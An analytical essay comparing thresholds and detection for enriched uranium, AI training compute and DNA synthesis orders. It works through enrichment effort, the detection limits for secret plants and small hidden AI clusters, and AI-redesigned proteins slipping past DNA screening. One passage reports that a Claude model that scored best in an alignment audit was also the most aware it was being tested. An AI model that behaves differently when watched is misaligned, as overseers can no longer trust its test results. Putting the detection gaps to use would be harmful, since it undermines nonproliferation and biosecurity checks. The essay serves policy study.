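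One reply is that the significant quantity is a planning tool. Inspectors use it to decide how often to visit and how much to measure, and a lower figure would mean many more visits for an agency with a limited budget. Another is that the figures allow for the large amount of material a first attempt would probably waste. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that a bomb needs that much material, and the agency defines a significant quantity by whether it can rule out a bomb.

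The error matters more for small stocks than for large ones. A large enrichment plant could make many significant quantities a year, and halving the official amount would only double an already alarming number. But sites with less than one significant quantity, such as a research reactor or laboratory with a few kilograms, get lighter inspection. If the official amount is too high, some of these sites hold enough for a bomb. Several such sites in one country could also be a greater concern together than any one of them alone.

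### Measuring the work in a stock of uranium

Weights describe a stock. Judging what a plant can do means counting separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant takes in feed and turns out a small amount of richer product and a large amount of depleted waste. The work depends on the weights of all three and on how far each is from an even mix of the two isotopes. Engineers express that distance with a "value function":

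V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. The separative work S is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Since no uranium disappears, the amount of product and the three shares determine the weights of feed and waste: F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w), and W = F − P.

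Take 1 kg of product at 90%, made from natural uranium (0.711%), with 0.3% left in the waste. The feed comes to 218.25 kg and the waste to 217.25 kg. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.7713 for the waste and 4.8689 for the feed, so:

S = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193 SWU

A significant quantity of HEU contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Producing it takes about 5,400 SWU, at 193 SWU per kilogram.

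Most of this work happens at low enrichment. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and fuel at 4.5% has about 21, so a plant making reactor fuel has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. About 76% of the work for 90% material is done by the time the uranium reaches 4.5%, if the formula is applied in two steps and the second step leaves waste as rich as natural uranium. If the operator strips that waste down to 0.3%, the share is nearer 70%. The share is over nine-tenths at 20% enrichment and about 98% at 60%, the level of Iran's most enriched stock.

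The 20% line therefore indicates whether material could go straight into a weapon, but very little about how much enrichment work remains. A stock just under the line is legally low-enriched, even though it has already undergone nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

The same arithmetic applies to the warning from Wood and colleagues about plants that fuel a single reactor. A large power reactor, of about 1,000 megawatts, needs roughly 130,000 SWU a year. At 5,400 SWU each, that is enough for about 24 significant quantities of HEU a year, or 48 if Cochran and Paine were right and the true threshold were half the official one.

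The official weights are not quite consistent with each other either. The IAEA counts 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU as one significant quantity. At 4.5% enrichment, that is about 1.7 tonnes of LEU, which holds enough for more than two significant quantities of HEU. Officials could justify this by the extra enrichment step and the time it takes, but that is a judgement about risk, not physics.

The physics behind these amounts does not change. Enriching a given amount of uranium to 90% takes the same number of separative work units (SWU) today as in 1970, although better centrifuges have made each unit cheaper. If the IAEA's weights are too high, they are too high by the same factor every year, so member states would need to correct them only once.

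### Lines for compute in European and American law

AI regulators wanted a number that a company would know before it finished training a model, so they used the count of training operations. A developer can estimate this count in advance because it plans the training run around the chips it has, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Two thresholds have come into use, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

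| Rule | Line | What it triggers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk" and extra safety duties | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the US government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Export controls on model weights | Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
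| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third state law in July 2026, modelled on the other two, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a draft federal bill in June that would have overridden state laws on AI development. By September Congress had passed no comprehensive law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), which noted that all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards.

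The European threshold is flexible. A company whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the legislature would have to change the threshold, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027.

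A model's compute total also depends on what the developer counts. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The European Commission's guidelines also count the operations used to generate synthetic training data. The same model can therefore have two different totals, whereas the mass of a piece of bomb material doesn't depend on which rules apply.

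### How fast a fixed line ages

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is awkward for regulators who set thresholds by training compute. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains, and Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever running a training job above 10²⁶ operations. Compute was still perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments use so much of it.

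According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned the same day that a 10²⁶ line used alone could miss capable models, and said it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules.

An anonymous LessWrong poster, backslashN (2026), wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was also bad news for proposed treaties that would verify compliance by monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have exceeded the line. That is a fair reading, and it means the line may still catch Anthropic's biggest models while missing others that matter.

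Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had already estimated how quickly such a line goes out of date. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that capability C grows with the logarithm of training operations F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family was built with one recipe, so only compute varied within it. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

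Suppose a lawmaker sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. A year later, a developer can reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. After 15 months the compute needed has fallen to 10²⁵, the European line, and after three years it is under 5 × 10²³. Biden's executive order set its line at 10²⁶ in October 2023. At this rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations then would take only about 4 × 10²³ today, far below every line in the table.

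The sixfold figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the three LLaMA families give different values of k. One family implied a twentyfold gain, which the researchers themselves distrusted. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of three to forty. Even at threefold a year, a fixed compute threshold would be ten times too high after about two years. Kaplan's disclosure fits the faster estimates better, but one company's figures cannot establish the rate for the whole industry.

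Meanwhile, the number of models above a fixed line can grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. As training gets cheaper and budgets rise, a fixed line covers more ordinary models but misses some efficient ones. The forecast relied on public estimates of training compute, so the true count may be lower if Kaplan is right about those estimates.

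### Attempts to repair the compute line

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed covering companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

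At the sixfold rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress. Kaplan's disclosure came about 14 months after California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so a cut to 10²⁵ would roughly restore the law to the level of capability it covered when it passed. The threshold would then start to go out of date again. The money tests keep small companies and universities out of the rules, but they also miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

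Another repair is to measure the model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before later training. Developers can measure it early, and it does not saturate as ordinary tests do. Kaplan objected that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

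Kaplan also thought developers could easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished product. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the reasoning is that customers don't buy pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by making it worse, but would lose sales by weakening the model's final abilities. A uranium operator has no such option, since making a batch look less enriched would mean lying about something an inspector can measure.

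That argument favours a line based on what the finished model can do. Anthropic's framework suggests that governments may eventually need one, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. Such a line would track the danger more closely, but regulators could apply it only after training, when somebody could already steal the model. Tests can also mislead. Kaplan conceded that Claude Fable 5.2, which scored best of four recent models in an alignment audit, was also the most aware that it was being tested.

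A badly placed threshold has lighter consequences for AI than for uranium, at least under American state law, where training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations triggers paperwork and public disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as something to decide while implementing California's law. A badly placed threshold is tolerable if crossing it only requires companies to disclose information, but it would be much less so if governments used the same number to license or forbid training.

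### Lengths and lists for DNA

Screening DNA orders requires deciding how long an order must be before a company checks it and which sequences count as dangerous. For years American guidance set the minimum at 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The US health department lowered it to 50 in revised guidance in 2023. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework for federally funded buyers that started at 200 and was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which put the planned drop to 50 in doubt.

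A lower threshold covers more orders but causes more false alarms. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so 200 nucleotides describe about 66 amino acids and 50 describe about 16. Harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives, so shorter pieces produce more meaningless matches and staff spend more time clearing innocent orders.

"Sequence of concern" has had a narrow and a broad definition. The narrow one covers sequences whose closest match is an organism or toxin on an official control list, unless the same sequence also occurs in something unlisted. Companies can apply it easily by comparing an order with a database. The broad one also covers sequences known to make an organism more harmful or a toxin more poisonous, whatever their source. The 2024 framework was to switch from the narrow definition to the broad one when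 the length threshold fell.

Biologists have long doubted that anyone could draw the broad line precisely. In 2010, a US National Research Council committee concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* that nobody could reliably predict from sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. It thought regulators could at least define when a piece of DNA belongs to an organism already on the list. Biologists now know more about which genes cause harm, so a list based on function is more feasible, but it needs constant updating and expert judgement.

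AI has begun to weaken the idea of similarity that both definitions rely on. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues tested whether four screening programs would recognise AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, 2025). They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. One program flagged 23% of the redesigned sequences. After developers updated their software, the programs flagged 72% of the sequences on average, and 97% of those judged most likely to work.

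The fix was quick and largely successful, which is encouraging for a control that depends on software. A company can install an update across its whole business in days, whereas the IAEA would have to persuade its member states to change a significant quantity. But 3% of the most worrying sequences still got through. The sequences that produce the same dangerous protein now far outnumber those on the list, and the programs will need further updates as design tools improve.

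### Whether a bomb is all-or-nothing and AI a matter of degree

One argument is that these comparisons inevitably favour uranium, because a threshold makes sense for bombs but is arbitrary for AI. A group with too little fissile material cannot produce a nuclear explosion, while a developer short of compute can still build a working model, only a somewhat worse one.

The figures from Ho and colleagues give this argument some support. With k at 0.168, cutting a developer's compute tenfold lowers capability by about 0.39 points on their scale. Leading models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so the cut equals about eight months of progress, or six to ten months depending on which LLaMA family's k is used. By contrast, a state denied nine-tenths of the HEU it needs for a bomb can't build one until it finds the rest.

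The nuclear half of the argument is overstated, however. The point at which a bomb becomes possible depends on its design, and regulators do not know which design a government has, so they cannot locate that point exactly. Cochran and Paine complained about this. The 20% line is also blurred. Physics provides only a range that contains every plausible threshold, but that range does not move.

AI may still have a capability threshold for a specific danger, because steady gains in general ability can produce sudden gains on a particular task. Ho and colleagues model a test score as an S-shaped curve that stays near zero while a model's capability is well below the test's difficulty, climbs quickly when the two are about equal, and flattens near the top. Helping somebody through every step of making a pathogen may work the same way, since a model that fails at one essential step may be of little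 use until it can do that step. Nobody knows where the threshold is for the worst cases, and the number of operations needed to reach it falls every year.

DNA is more like bomb material than compute is, because the danger is nearly all-or-nothing. A virus missing an essential gene generally cannot reproduce. But DNA synthesis companies see fragments rather than complete viruses, so they have to judge by resemblance whether each fragment belongs to something dangerous.

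## Finding undeclared production

Inspectors can apply a threshold only to plants and stocks they know about. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* that inspectors have the means to check declared material at declared sites with high confidence, but that a government could still keep back old material or make more in secret. Inspectors need other methods to find a secret plant, and intelligence agencies, exiles and academics with satellite images do much of the searching.

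### Why a centrifuge hall is hard to see

The first enrichment plants were enormous. The United States used gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. In this method, pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers that let slightly more of the lighter isotope through. Each barrier separates the isotopes so slightly that a plant needs thousands of stages in a row, with the pumps running constantly. The main building was half a mile long, and engineers built a power station to supply it.

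Plutonium reactors are conspicuous because of their heat. To make one significant quantity of plutonium in a year, a reactor has to produce more than 20 megawatts of heat continuously, and its operators have to release that heat into a river or the air.

Centrifuge plants have neither problem. Diffusion took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while modern centrifuges take about 50. A significant quantity of HEU needs about 5,400 SWU, so a plant making one a year would draw, on average:

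5,400 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 31 kilowatts

That is far less than a supermarket uses. Older centrifuges need more, but not enough to stand out. Diffusion would need about 1.5 megawatts for the same work, and real diffusion plants drew hundreds of megawatts because nobody could build a practical one that small. Centrifuge plants also release very little uranium, because the gas inside is below atmospheric pressure and a leaking pipe sucks air in.

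Commercial centrifuge plants are still easy to find, because fuelling many reactors takes a large site. Hui Zhang, who tracks China's nuclear industry, used satellite images to follow a new plant at Emeishan from the start of construction in late 2024 to the completion of its main building and cooling towers in April 2026. Zhang estimates its capacity at 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year. A government that only wants bombs can build a much smaller plant. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, put the capacity of all North Korea's plants at 90,900 SWU a year, around a twentieth of Emeishan's, according to *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), 2026).

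Analysts can photograph a plant and still misjudge what it can produce. American analysts had overhead photographs of China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou before the 1964 test, but they did not think it was ready to supply a bomb, so they wrongly expected China to use plutonium.

### What each kind of search can find

Satellites can photograph almost any site on Earth, showing construction, the size and shape of a building, and often its power supply and cooling. The images are most useful to analysts who already know what they are looking for. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told his board about a new building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, that resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson near Pyongyang. Lewis and Lair had been watching the same building, which they describe in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*. The North Koreans had kept reusing a similar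 plan. The new building's central hall was about 95 metres long and 24 wide. Older enrichment halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long inside, and so are the original ones at Kahuta in Pakistan, whose director, A.Q. Khan, helped North Korea start enriching uranium in the 1990s.

North Korea then supplied the proof itself in June 2026, when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a plant whose location they did not give. The IAEA matched the photographs to satellite images taken during construction and concluded that the new building could hold up to 28 cascades on two floors, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Lewis and Lair had worked through cases of 24, 28 and 32 cascades a year earlier.

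Outside estimates of the plants' capacity still disagree. Adding the new building to Lewis and Lair's figures for the older halls gives 66,000 to 71,000 SWU a year for the whole country, well below VERTIC's 90,900. The first estimate corresponds to about 11 or 12 significant quantities of HEU a year, and VERTIC's to about 13 or 14.

Satellite images miss work done underground or inside an existing building, and they can also cause false alarms. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was for a secret reactor, but American inspectors who visited in May 1999 found only empty tunnels.

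**Heat and electricity.** Thermal cameras on satellites can detect the warm water that a working reactor discharges, but the images don't always show which reactor it comes from. VERTIC's analysis of thermal images from October 2026 is consistent with China's second CFR-600 reactor having started up, but Zhang points out that it shares an outlet with the first, so temperature alone cannot confirm this. Thermal imaging also cannot detect an unfinished reactor, such as the Syrian one in the table below, because it gives off no heat. A small centrifuge plant uses so little electricity that searching for one in electricity records is close to hopeless.

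Krypton-85 forms during fission and stays in spent fuel until a reprocessing plant breaks the fuel open. It hardly reacts with anything, so it drifts away on the wind. Between 1985 and 1988, scientists took weekly air samples at five distances from the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in West Germany to see how often they could detect the separation of 4 kg of plutonium in a week. They detected it 80–90% of the time within a kilometre, 70% at 5 km, 40% at 39 km and 15% at 130 km. Fuel for weapon-grade plutonium spends less time in the reactor and releases about half as much krypton per kilogram of plutonium, so the same detection rates would apply to 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, or one significant quantity, a week.

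Decades of declared reprocessing have left krypton-85 in the air, which makes small new releases hard to spot. *Present and future potential of krypton-85* concluded that only plants separating a significant quantity a week or more have a chance of being found at a reasonable cost. Few new weapons programmes would work that fast. The paper recommended collecting air samples at random places, since a fixed worldwide network would probably cost too much. It also argued that declared plants would have to cut their emissions before anyone could find small secret plants.

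Krypton is much more useful for watching a known plant. IPFM's *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* found that two or three stations downwind of Dimona in Israel, or of Yongbyon, could confirm that reprocessing had stopped there. The stations could not accurately measure how much plutonium a working plant was separating.

**Particles.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton squares, and laboratories measure the isotopes in specks of dust too small to see. The IAEA first used this kind of sampling in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It can detect past work even after someone has cleaned up. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store, and Iran emptied it. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and still found particles of processed uranium. The method's weakness is that someone has to enter the building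 to take samples. It can also be hard to establish where a particle came from. After inspectors found HEU particles in Iran in 2003, it took about two years to trace most of them to second-hand parts from Pakistan.

Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed searching for the conversion plants that turn uranium into gas for centrifuges. Gas that escapes from these plants reacts with moisture in the air to form particles, which the wind could carry to a distant sampler. The proposal rested on rough estimates of emissions, because little data existed. A later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), found that nobody had yet put a robust detection system into use. It cited the cost, the limits of the detectors and the ease of countermeasures, and argued that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods.

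**Purchases.** Builders of a centrifuge plant need special metals, pumps and electronics, and often buy them abroad. Customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s match the type of centrifuge it uses today, according to Lewis and Lair. Purchase records can reveal a programme years before a building appears, but they rarely show where the equipment ended up. They can also mislead, because most of the goods have other uses. In 2002 the American government argued that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, but investigators later concluded that they were for artillery rockets.

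**Defectors and spies.** People can report what is happening inside a building, where satellites cannot see. In 1991 an Iraqi defector told American officials about a large secret programme to separate uranium isotopes with electromagnets, a wartime method that most experts thought obsolete. IAEA inspectors had been routinely visiting one of the sites involved to inspect declared material. But informants come forward by chance, and some lie or have political motives.

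### How long the known plants stayed secret

The dates in this table are approximate. "Exposure" means the date when the public or the IAEA learned of the site. A spy agency may have learned of it earlier.

| Site | Construction began | Exposure | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran: centrifuge plant | About 2001 | August 2002 | One to two years | An Iranian exile group announced it |
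| Fordow, Iran: centrifuge plant inside a mountain | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Two to three years | Iran wrote to the IAEA, and American, British and French leaders announced it days later |
| Al Kibar, Syria: plutonium reactor | About 2001 | September 2007 | Six years | Israel obtained photographs of the inside and bombed it |
| Kangson, North Korea: centrifuge plant | About 2002 | 2018 | Sixteen years | American researchers identified it from satellite images |
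| Yongbyon, North Korea: first centrifuge hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | Nineteen months | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |
| Yongbyon: plant reported in June 2026 | December 2024 | June 2025 | Six months | The IAEA noticed the building, and North Korea showed the inside a year later |

Governments sometimes knew about undeclared sites long before they said so publicly. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for years. They had a reason to wait, since announcing a discovery can reveal how an agency made it and gives the builders a chance to move the work elsewhere.

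Whether a plant was exposed before it had made anything matters more than how long exposure took. Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were exposed before they had made anything, but Kangson may have been exposed far too late. Lewis and Lair put its capacity at about 73 kg of HEU a year. Nobody outside North Korea knows when it reached full production, but ten years at that rate before the public knew the plant existed would have yielded 730 kg, or about 26 significant quantities.

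The newest plant at Yongbyon took the least time to find. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) dates the start of construction to mid-December 2024 and the completion of the exterior to early June 2025, when the IAEA first mentioned the plant. Analysts were already watching the site and knew the building's plan. CSIS reported that in March 2026 Grossi said the plant's power supply and cooling also resembled Kangson's.

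Finding the plant early did not stop it. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009, and a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant went up between mid-September and late October 2026, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) reported Kim's statement that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Outsiders can act on a discovery only if they have leverage over the plant's owner, and by 2025 other governments had little left to threaten North Korea with.

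### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement. In response, Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning and the visit never took place.

Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and it has not shown them the Isfahan plant or its design plans. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, which was among the targets of the bombing. But a senior diplomat told Reuters, in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), that its location and status were still unknown. In a confidential report on 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the declaration, the IAEA told its member states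 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or "whether it contains nuclear material". It said it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would not allow a visit.

It could matter a great deal whether the hall holds a working enrichment plant or has no centrifuges, and the two look the same from outside. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. A working plant close to that material would need to do very little more enrichment to reach weapons grade, so it would be much more alarming than an empty hall.

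Iran could wait so long to report the Fordow plant because of an old dispute over when a state must report new construction. The IAEA's original rule required a state to submit design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could lawfully finish most of a plant before telling anyone. After the failure in Iraq, the agency asked states to report as soon as they decided to build. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The agency replied that no state could make that change alone, but Iran still cited the old rule to defend its late report of Fordow.

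Even a formal declaration may add little to what inspectors know. The IAEA knows the Isfahan plant's name and which city it is in, but for practical purposes the plant is still undeclared.

### Plants that nobody has found

Every plant in the table eventually came to light, so the table cannot show how long a well-hidden plant lasts. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a secret plant has the same chance of exposure every year. The six delays in the table add up to about 28 years, which gives a rate of about 0.21 exposures a year. At that rate, about a third of secret plants would still be hidden after five years:

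e^(−0.21 × 5) ≈ 0.35

If there is one more plant, 20 years old and still undiscovered, the six exposures are spread over 48 years, and the estimated share of plants still hidden after five years rises to just over half. With two such plants, it rises to nearly two-thirds. Six cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and the chance of exposure varies from country to country, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the answer is to plants missing from the list.

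Chance also affected which plants people found. Iraq's electromagnetic programme came to light after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. Without that war, inspectors might have gone on visiting declared stores while Iraq expanded its secret plants. Analysts also search hardest in countries they already distrust, and every site in the table belonged to a government that the United States regarded as hostile. South Korea, by contrast, disclosed its own work. Its scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to about 77%, and the outside world learned of it only when South Korea reported it to the IAEA in 2004. South Korea did so under the Additional Protocol, which the agency drew up after the discoveries in Iraq and which requires states to declare more of their nuclear work and admit inspectors to more places.

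There are reasons to think few plants remain undiscovered. A government that builds a bomb usually wants others to know or at least suspect, and the list of nuclear-armed states has not changed since 2006. A weapons programme also needs far more people and purchases than an enrichment hall alone, and any of these could expose it. Kemp is more pessimistic, arguing that centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect and that governments may have to return to addressing the motives for building a bomb, according to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme. That conclusion is stronger than the record supports. Analysts found the newest North Korean plant within months, but only because they knew where to look and what it would look like.

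### Data centres that show from space and clusters that do not

AI data centres are easier to see than centrifuge halls because their chips use a great deal of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat. The research group Epoch AI maps them from news reports, building permits and satellite images. The map covered 13 American sites when the project began, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Data centers* now lists 96 sites in several countries, whose chips and other computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. The largest, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1.037 gigawatts.

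Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse. They look for cooling units with fans on the roof or alongside, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much power the chips use. Their estimate for a Google site in Omaha almost exactly matched a permit document. Their first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of its size. They had mistaken one type of cooling for another. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

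The map covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Nobody was trying to hide most of these sites. Epoch AI found many of them through press coverage and company announcements, which a secret project would avoid, so outsiders would probably be worse at finding hidden data centres than the map suggests.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They measured size in H100s, Nvidia chips that serve as a common unit.

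| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10-megawatt boundary is based mainly on one test, in which a program for recognising data centres found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

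Sites below the boundary can already carry out important training runs. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. At this speed, 1,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little under six months. If algorithms have kept improving sixfold a year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, these chips would now need about a week to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If the rate has been threefold, they would need about two months.

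Compute is still much easier to detect than enrichment. A container of 100 chips draws about three times as much power as a centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity of HEU a year. But the enrichment work needed for a bomb is fixed, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. So the detection method for compute gets weaker each year, even if the satellites improve.

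Another approach is to trace the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough, and high, upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before it took effect.

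Proposals for inspecting data centres borrow heavily from nuclear practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does, and asking suppliers of cooling and power equipment for their records. It notes that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer splits its chips among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that thermal images could reveal buildings that stay at about the same temperature day and night because their chips run continuously. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

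None of these physical searches would reveal a forbidden training run on rented chips. AI companies often rent chips in data centres that belong to other firms, and Epoch AI says that the arrangement for a given site is often secret. A developer could train a model in a known data centre without changing anything visible from outside. The nuclear equivalent would be making HEU in a declared plant, which inspectors can detect by sampling the uranium. To detect a forbidden training run, inspectors would need the owner's records or equipment that monitors the chips.

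### DNA synthesis gives off no signal

A laboratory that makes DNA needs no special building or power supply. It uses small amounts of ordinary chemicals, and its product fits in an envelope. Satellite images would not identify it, and air samples taken nearby would not reveal which sequences it makes. Swabbing the equipment might pick up traces of DNA, but inspectors would first have to suspect the laboratory and be allowed inside.

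The remaining sources of evidence are the makers of synthesis machines and chemicals, who know who their customers are, and colleagues, who may notice an odd project. Both sources are weaker than in the nuclear case, because thousands of legitimate laboratories buy the same things and a dangerous project may involve only one or two people.

Companies that sell DNA to strangers are easier to find, since they have to advertise. A regulator could list them, send each one test orders and notice when a new one opens. This method would not find a laboratory that makes DNA for its own use, and benchtop machines that print DNA on site are making such laboratories more common.

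## Accounting for declared material

A government could get bomb material without building a secret plant by taking some from a plant it has declared. Inspectors guard against this with bookkeeping. Uranium and plutonium do not disappear, apart from slow radioactive decay, so the amount a plant held at the start of the year, plus what came in, minus what went out, should match the amount there at the end.

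### A year at an inspected plant

Accounting starts before a plant opens, when the government sends the IAEA the design. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings and choose the points where they will take measurements. Once the plant is running, the operator records every batch of nuclear material that enters or leaves, and the government reports the changes to the agency. About once a year the operator pauses work, empties the equipment as far as possible and lists all the material on site. Inspectors then check the list.

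They cannot measure everything, so they pick items at random. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Somebody who wanted 8 kg, one significant quantity, would have to empty four cans. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors need to measure about 88:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)) = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 88

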